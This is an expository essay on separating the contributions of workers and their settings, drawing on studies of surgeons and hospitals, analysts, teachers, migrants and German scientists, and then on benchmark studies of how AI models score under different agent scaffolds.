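Mourot (2024), in *Should Top Surgeons Practice at Top Hospitals?*, asked whether good hospitals do more for good surgeons or for poor ones. The data cover 111,059 bypass patients, 2,911 surgeons and 1,167 hospitals between 2011 and 2017. All the patients were on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Almost 40 percent of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. The median surgeon had only 37 operations in the data and so could expect about two deaths, too few to judge any individual. Mourot therefore sorted the surgeons and the hospitals into five groups each and estimated survival for each of the 25 pairings.

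The best surgeons' patients usually survived wherever they had the operation, but the weakest surgeons' patients did much better at good hospitals than at bad ones. Medical research suggests this is because good hospitals notice complications quickly and treat them. Complications are only slightly more common at hospitals with high death rates after bypass surgery (24.2 percent of patients) than at hospitals with low death rates (21.1 percent). But 18.9 percent of patients with complications die at the high-mortality hospitals, compared with 6.2 percent at the low-mortality ones.

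An invented example shows how this produces Mourot's pattern. A careful surgeon's patients have complications 10 percent of the time, and a careless surgeon's patients have them 30 percent of the time. At one hospital, a fifth of patients with complications die, and at the other, a twentieth die.

| Deaths per 100 patients | Hospital that loses a fifth | Hospital that loses a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
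| Careful surgeon | 2 | 0.5 |
| Careless surgeon | 6 | 1.5 |

If each surgeon has 100 patients and each hospital has room for 100, the better hospital saves 4.5 more of the careless surgeon's patients than the other hospital would, and 1.5 more of the careful surgeon's. Total deaths are 6.5 if the careful surgeon works in the better hospital and 3.5 if the careless surgeon does.

A statistical model without an interaction between surgeon and hospital would estimate that the better hospital saves 3 patients in every 100, whoever operates. It would also predict 5 deaths under either arrangement, because the sum of two separate effects is the same however they are paired, so a manager using the model would have no reason to move anyone. When Mourot fitted a model of this kind to the real data, hospitals accounted for only about a tenth of the explained variation in survival and surgeons for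 up to six times as much. The choice of hospital still matters a great deal for the patients of weak surgeons, but a reader could miss this from those shares alone.

The pattern is the reverse of O-ring production, where a good worker is worth most among other good workers. A bypass patient usually dies only if the surgery goes wrong and the hospital then fails to manage the complications, so a good surgeon or a good hospital can make up for the other's failings. Yet surgeons sort as Kremer's theory predicts, with the best surgeons at the best hospitals. Sorting is therefore weak evidence that inputs are complements. Surgeons may prefer a famous hospital because it attracts patients, whether or not they are most useful there.

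In Mourot's simulations, sending the weakest surgeons to the best hospitals cut deaths within 30 days by 20 percent, or about 800 a year among Medicare patients. Assigning surgeons at random cut deaths by 6 percent. More than half of the gain was possible without moving any surgeon to another region. These figures are probably optimistic, because the model assumes that surgeons don't improve as they do more operations at a hospital. If Huckman and Pisano are right, practice at a particular hospital lowers patients' risk of death, and surgeons who moved would lose that benefit for a while.

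An interaction can also appear on one scale and not on another. Suppose a good hospital doubles every patient's odds of survival. A surgeon whose patients survive 90 percent of the time would reach about 95 percent, and one at 98 percent would reach about 99. The hospital multiplies the odds equally for both surgeons, so there is no interaction on that scale, but in percentage points it helps the weaker surgeon nearly five times as much. Mourot notes that the results are consistent with an additive model of this sort. Percentage points are the right scale for counting lives, but on any test where the best performers already score close to 100 percent, good tools will tend to look like a substitute for ability.

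None of these studies can show how much of a hospital's effect comes from its equipment, because a surgeon who moves to another hospital changes operating theatres, nurses and managers all at once. The research that Mourot cites links successful rescue to better staffing and communication, which points to organization more than to tools.

### Analysts and teachers

*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) found that when star stock analysts changed employers, their performance on average fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years, even though their work seems to need little equipment. The size of the drop depended on the move. An earlier version of the study (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) used records from investment banks between 1988 and 1996.

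| Type of move | What happened to performance |
|---|---|
| To a firm with lesser capabilities | Among the largest declines |
| Alone, without teammates | Among the largest declines |
| To an equally capable firm | Fell for two years |
| To a more capable firm | No significant decline |
| With teammates | No significant decline |

These differences help explain what the analysts lost by moving better than an average would. Support is about equally good at equally capable firms, so the two bad years after a move between them probably came from having to learn new people and procedures. Analysts who brought their team kept some of their old organization. The decline was worst for those who moved to less capable firms, so a firm's resources seem to matter in themselves.

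Some decline after a move is to be expected, because analysts become stars in unusually good years. That can't easily explain why those who moved with colleagues didn't decline, unless analysts who could persuade a team to follow them were better to begin with. Star rankings in this industry also come from a poll of investors, who may forget an analyst who has moved to a firm with fewer clients, so part of the measured decline may reflect lost visibility.

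Part of a teacher's measured effectiveness does not carry over to a new school. Kirabo Jackson (2013), in *Match Quality, Worker Productivity, and Worker Mobility*, used pupils' test scores to separate how good a teacher is in general from how well the teacher suits a particular school. According to Mourot's summary, the match accounts for between 10 and 40 percent of what researchers typically credit to the teacher. A head teacher who hired candidates only on their pupils' past test scores would therefore expect too much from some and too little from others.

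Unlike the star analysts, teachers tended to do better after moving. This would make sense if teachers leave schools that don't suit them, while star analysts already have jobs that suit them well. It would also make the observed moves a biased sample of possible moves, so these results don't show what would happen to teachers whom an education ministry reassigned at random, or to ordinary analysts who changed jobs. Jackson's estimate combines everything that makes a school suit a teacher, including its textbooks, head and pupils, without separating their effects.

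### Moving to a richer country

Equipment is broadly similar across hospitals in the same state or banks on the same street, but it differs between countries, so workers who cross a border can experience a much larger change. In *The Place Premium* (2008), Michael Clemens, Claudio Montenegro and Lant Pritchett compared the pay of immigrants in the United States with that of people still living in the immigrants' home countries. They matched workers on country of birth, country and years of education, experience, sex, and whether they lived in an urban or rural area, and adjusted pay for price differences between the countries.

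People who emigrate may be more able or ambitious than neighbours with the same schooling, so Clemens, Montenegro and Pritchett reduced their estimates to allow for this. They then estimated that a Bolivian worker would earn 2.7 times as much in the United States as an equally productive worker in Bolivia. Bolivia was the median of the 42 countries, and the ratio for Nigeria was 8.4.

Lutz Hendricks and Todd Schoellman had a more direct way to deal with selection. In *Human Capital and Development Accounting* (2018), they used a survey that asked immigrants to the United States what they had earned before they left, so they could compare each person with themselves. They wanted to know how much of the gap between rich and poor countries comes from the workers and how much from the place. If output per worker is the product of a worker part and a country part, then

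country's share of the gap = log of the migrant's wage gain ÷ log of the gap in output per worker

Suppose output per worker is 10 times as high in the United States as in a migrant's home country, and the migrant's pay rises 2.5 times after moving. The country then accounts for about 40 percent of the gap, measured in logs, and the workers account for the remaining factor of 4. These round numbers are close to what Hendricks and Schoellman found. Migrants' pay rose by less than half of the output gap when they moved, and the best estimate of the workers' share was 60 percent, with a range from one half to two thirds.

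The two studies can be reconciled, because a move that nearly triples a worker's pay is a large gain from the place, yet a factor of 2.7 still explains less than half of a tenfold gap. The division between place and worker also depends on whether migrants can use their skills in the new job. If an engineer ends up driving a taxi, the gain from the place looks smaller than it is. The workers' share also reflects schooling and health, which poor countries might have improved if they had been richer, so it doesn't measure anything innate.

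Moving to another country changes many things about a worker's situation at once. A carpenter who emigrates to a richer country gets a better saw, a better-run workshop, a steadier electricity supply, richer customers and courts that make them pay their bills. A barber uses much the same scissors in La Paz as in Chicago and cuts about as many heads of hair in a day, but earns far more in Chicago because haircuts cost more there. Migration can show how much of a worker's pay depends on all these things together, but it shows very little about which of them matter.

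### Losing scientists and losing buildings

To separate the effect of people from that of their tools, a researcher would ideally remove one and leave the other, in places with the same laws and customs. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses something close to this from German and Austrian universities. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and others it considered politically unreliable, and some science departments lost many people while others lost none. During the Second World War, Allied bombing destroyed the buildings of some departments and spared others. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing was a response to how much research a department produced.

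In the short run, losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical difference between departments), while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. The damage from the bombs didn't last, but departments that had lost scientists were still producing less in 1980. Losing eminent scientists did particular harm, seemingly in part because good scientists attract others.

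Losing a tenth of the scientists is not equivalent to losing a tenth of the buildings. A mathematician can work at home, and a chemist who has lost one laboratory in ten can share another. The small short-run effect of losing buildings therefore applies to partial losses, and may badly understate the effect of losing every laboratory in a department. The bombing also came at the end of a war that disrupted research everywhere, so there was less output left for the loss of a building to reduce.

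The difference in recovery is more informative, because departments that lost buildings got them back but those that lost scientists did not find equally good replacements. This resembles the growth model in which capital catches up with ability, except that governments paid for the reconstruction and rebuilt universities in general instead of rewarding the ablest departments. Of all these studies, Waldinger's most cleanly separates the effects of people from those of physical capital, because the surviving departments worked under the same national institutions. It is less useful for isolating the effect of organization, because a dismissed professor was also a teacher, a colleague and often the head of the laboratory, and the estimates count the loss of all these roles as the loss of a scientist.

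## How AI models score under different scaffolds

AI researchers can run the same model in several scaffolds on the same tasks, whereas economists can't make every surgeon operate in every hospital. Researchers can also start each run with no memory of the last. Because they assign the scaffolds, self-selection doesn't arise.

Suppose that two models each run in two scaffolds and get these average scores.

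| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| Average | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Model A averages 10 points more than the overall average and Model B 10 points less, so the model effects are +10 and −10. Both scaffolds average 45, so the scaffold effects are zero. From these effects alone, Model A should score 55 in either scaffold. It actually scores 5 points more in X and 5 less in Y, and Model B does the opposite. These differences are the interaction. If researchers repeat each run, they can also measure chance:

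score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

Each part's share of the total variation is the sum of its squares over all the runs, divided by the total for all the parts. Here the squares add up to 400 for the model, 100 for the interaction and 0 for the scaffold, so the shares are 80, 20 and 0 percent. Yet changing the scaffold moves each model's score by 10 points, so we have to count the scaffold effect and the interaction together to find out how much scaffolds matter.

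### Five models in five scaffolds

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran this experiment with five open-weight models, which anyone can download, in five scaffolds. The 107 medical tasks included calculating a patient's risk scores and contesting a refused insurance claim. They ran each combination of model, scaffold and task three times, for 8,025 runs in all. Each model had the same limits on time and on how much text it could take in, whichever scaffold it used. The table gives each part's share of the variation, in percent.

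| | Clinical calculation | Searching long records | Data workflows | Using a browser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73 | 47 | 36 | 73 | 58 |
| Scaffold | 5 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Interaction | 10 | 14 | 14 | 9 | 12 |
| Run-to-run | 12 | 13 | 40 | 8 | 18 |

On average, the scaffold and its interaction with the model together explain about a quarter of the variation. Part of the interaction is probably chance, because with only three runs each, some model-scaffold pairs will look well matched by luck. Even with no true interaction, this calculation would show one about a third as large as the run-to-run share. That would be 13 percent for data workflows, nearly all of the 14 percent in the table, and 6 percent on average, half of the apparent interaction. The evidence for a real interaction therefore comes from the other three kinds of task.

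No scaffold was best for every model and type of task. On clinical calculation, for example, the Hermes scaffold scored highest with three of the models, Claude Code with one and Codex with another. Most of the leads were small, and the leader was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only 2 of the 20 combinations of model and task type. In both, the leader was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

Much of the scaffold's effect came from whether the system gave an answer. On calculations and record searches, the share of runs that produced an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that a model answered in every scaffold, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. One scaffold ran out of time in 50 of 96 calculation runs with the model Qwen3.6, so a low score there is weak evidence of whether Qwen3.6 can do the calculation.

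Wang and colleagues also built a scaffold and switched off one feature at a time. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on browser tasks by 18 percentage points but did not change Qwen3.6's. Replacing the list of tools with a search function tripled the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that Qwen3.6 used on calculation, with no change in its score. Qwen3.6 found the tools but then tried to call them directly, and the scaffold rejected the calls. Testing one feature at a time shows more clearly than comparing whole scaffolds why a feature suits one model and not another.

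### Rankings that change with the scaffold

Newer and more capable models show larger reversals. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. One was a set of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, which tests difficult work at the command line. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models solved.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
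|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57 | 49 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35 | 52 |
| PI | 30 | 60 |
| openJiuwen | 41 | 54 |

Claude leads by only five tasks in OpenHands, which could be chance because each score comes from a single run of each task. But the gap between the models changes by 38 percentage points, or 24 tasks, between OpenHands and PI, and chance is much less likely to explain a change that large. A buyer who saw only the PI scores would choose GPT, but might choose Claude after seeing only the OpenHands scores.

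Some of the differences in score between scaffolds have simple causes. PI puts no time limit on commands, so a command that hangs can block the whole run. GPT usually set its own time limits. A limit in the scaffold substitutes for these, so it helps least when the model already sets its own. OpenHands ends a run after several identical failed actions. This stopped 55 runs, 48 of which used Kimi K3, which kept requesting an edit without supplying the text. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, so a good match between model and scaffold can persist across tasks. For the other four models, the best scaffold depended on the benchmark.

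Models did not always score highest with their own developer's scaffold. Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on two of the three benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it on Terminal-Bench 4. OpenAI's Codex was not GPT's best scaffold on any of the three.

The interaction was at least as large on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a system can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the following percentages of 39 tasks solved.

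| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 100 | 51 |
| OpenCode | 82 | 85 |
| The developer's own | 92 | 95 |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Claude and by far the worst for GPT, which scored 44 points lower in it than in Codex. GPT got its answer by looking at an image of a graph in 56 percent of cases in CORE-Agent, compared with 1 percent in Codex. Models that resorted to this after failing to run the code properly were right only about half the time. Reasoning settings varied between some of the runs, but GPT's setting was the same in CORE-Agent and Codex, so this is unlikely to explain the gap.

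A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its score. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82 percent of the tasks with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold cannot be cleanly separated.

GAIA tests general-purpose assistants with questions that require browsing and reading files. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds across five models. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56 percent of the harder questions correctly in one scaffold and 84 percent in another. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 4 to 6 points between scaffolds. No matter how Starace treated the failed runs, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that scaffolds affect all the models equally.

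The size of the gap for Claude is less certain. The 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a technical fault at Anthropic, and counting them as wrong halves it. The scaffold with the lowest score also had a different web tool and no text editor, so several things changed at once, as with the surgeons who changed hospitals. The other two scaffolds had identical tools and improved Claude's odds of success by similar amounts, so the tools may explain much of the difference.

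### What leaderboards can and cannot separate

Most published scores come from teams that each choose a model and a scaffold and submit their result, rather than from planned experiments. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, audited submissions to SWE-bench, which tests whether systems can fix real problems in software projects. Fewer than half of the 134 submissions to the main version, which has 500 problems, clearly identified a single model.

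Among models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 15.6 percentage points. Among scaffolds that appeared with at least two models, the median gap between the best and worst models was 12.0 points. These figures come from different sets of model-scaffold pairings, so they don't show that scaffolds matter more than models. Scores also varied by a median of 5.4 points when a team submitted the same pairing more than once.

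Liu and colleagues then fitted an additive model, with one effect for each AI model, one for each scaffold and no interaction, to 20 pairings. It accounted for 98.9 percent of the variation in scores (R² = 0.989). This is weaker evidence than it looks that model and scaffold have separate effects, because the pairings covered ten scaffolds and seven AI models, so the fit had about 16 adjustable numbers for 20 scores. Random scores would typically give an R² of about 0.79. The actual fit is better than that, but with only four more scores than adjustable numbers, it had little chance of revealing an interaction.

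A more direct test runs two models with each of two scaffolds. For example, the EPAM AI/Run scaffold solved 95 more problems than SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 51 more with Claude Sonnet 4. The interaction is the difference between those two gaps, 44 problems. Six of nine such comparisons were statistically significant. In two of them, the order of the scaffolds reversed when the model changed. One scaffold solved more problems than EPAM's with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, but not with both.

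These reversals are weaker evidence than those from planned experiments. EPAM submitted its scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and solved 198, 277 and then 314 problems. That range of 116 problems is larger than the interaction in either reversal (about 76 and 83 problems). The audit averaged repeated submissions, but its tests allowed only for the choice of problems, not for changes in a scaffold between submissions. Teams may also have put more work into some pairings than others. The audit shows that a fixed correction for each scaffold would not recover a ranking of the models, but it can't show what the scaffolds caused.

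Leaderboards rank complete systems reliably, but they rank the underlying models less reliably. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied nine benchmarks from one large leaderboard and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each ranking would hold up under new conditions. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for rankings of model and scaffold pairings, given new tasks of the same kind. It was between 0.15 and 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves, which should also hold up when the scaffold changes.

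Adding more tasks can't close this gap. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

M / (M + I/n)

where M is the variance between models, I is the variance of the interaction and n is the number of scaffolds. The scaffold's own effect doesn't appear because it raises every model equally and so leaves the ranking alone. If M and I are equal, reliability is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four, however many tasks each model does. On the real benchmarks, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are imprecise, but the formula explains why testing in more scaffolds is often a better use of money than writing more questions.

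*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes making model comparisons valid by running every model either in one specified scaffold or in every scaffold. Using a single scaffold requires fewer runs, but the comparison is fair only within that scaffold, as the reversal on Terminal-Bench 4 shows.

### Why some studies find little effect

Several comparisons found that the scaffold made little difference to success. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of the differences were indistinguishable from zero, but the tokens used per solved task differed about 40-fold. Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, which may have removed some of the differences that other studies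 measured. Their sample was also small, so the largest difference, 8 points, was consistent with anything from no effect to 18 points.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8 percent of SWE-bench problems in a scaffold with about 100 lines of code and 77.6 percent in a much more elaborate one. The choice of scaffold can also affect one model much more than another. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than one percentage point across four scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by 22.5 points.

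Results therefore depend on which models a study includes. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. For nine of the models, the gap in average score between the best and worst scaffolds was 5 to 10 points. For Qwen3.8-27B it was 39 points, because the model did very badly in two scaffolds. The result of applying the decomposition to the published averages depends a lot on this one model.

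| Share of the variation | All ten models | Without Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 51 percent | 71 percent |
| Scaffold | 11 percent | 11 percent |
| Interaction and chance | 38 percent | 17 percent |

Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so their results can't separate the interaction between the two from chance. They also tested whether matching scaffolds to models was useful. They chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then compared these choices with a single scaffold for all models on other tasks. Matching changed the average score by less than 0.2 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. A customer who needs every section of a report finished would gain a little from a better match, but one who can use a partly finished report could ignore the interaction.

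A reversal can also be important even if it accounts for only a small share of the variation. Across all five models and four scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 4, the model accounts for 88 percent of the variation, the scaffold for 2 percent, and interaction and chance for the other 10. The model's share is so large because two of the five models solved far fewer tasks than the rest. Removing those two would increase the shares for the scaffold and interaction without changing Claude's or GPT's scores.

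The scaffold's share of the variation in scores also shrinks when researchers analyze individual answers instead of averages. Suppose a model passes 80 percent of questions in one scaffold and 70 percent in another. Nearly all the variation between its two average scores comes from the scaffold. But if each pass counts as 1 and each failure as 0, the scaffold explains only about 1 percent of the variation, because most of the variation comes from the model passing some questions and failing others within each scaffold.

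This helps to explain a result in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six models on measures such as bias and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Across 60,112 answers, the choice between no scaffold and three scaffolds explained only 0.5 percent of the variation. On average, two of the scaffolds changed safety scores by less than 2 points. The third lowered them by 7.3 points, largely because it split up multiple-choice questions and lost the answer options. Its effect also differed between models. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Both changes may reflect the missing options more than how sycophantic the models are.

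A scaffold can also make models look alike by doing their work for them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which systems collect and clean trade records. The scaffold decided when to retry, which duplicates to remove and what to submit. Two leading models both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no AI model scored 96.8. The scoring also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the models made the decisions themselves and their records were checked against the right answers, scores ranged from 0 to 0.97 out of 1. Neither change was enough on its own. In the original test, the scaffold substituted for the model's ability so well that the score carried almost no information about the model.

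### Affordances the studies did not vary

The scaffolds in these studies cover a limited range. Most let a model read and edit files, run commands and search for information, and they differ mainly in how they describe the tools, handle errors, shorten long histories and decide when to stop. These differences are more like differences in a hospital's staffing and routines than in its equipment. Apart from the web tools on GAIA, the studies provide little evidence on what happens when a model gains or loses a kind of access.

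None of these studies compares the same model with and without the affordances that matter most for large-scale harm, such as a bank account, a laboratory robot or the authority to approve a payment. The medical tasks use simulated hospital and insurance systems, so a mistaken claim has no real consequences. The tests also don't reward a system for gaining more access than it started with. Harness-Bench gives zero to any run that takes a prohibited action, which is sensible for office work but means that its scores can't measure how well a model acquires tools.

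Several of the studies record money, but only as the cost of running the system. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks. None of these studies tested how a model's results change with the amount of money it can spend, for example by giving it $5 in one run and $5,000 in another.
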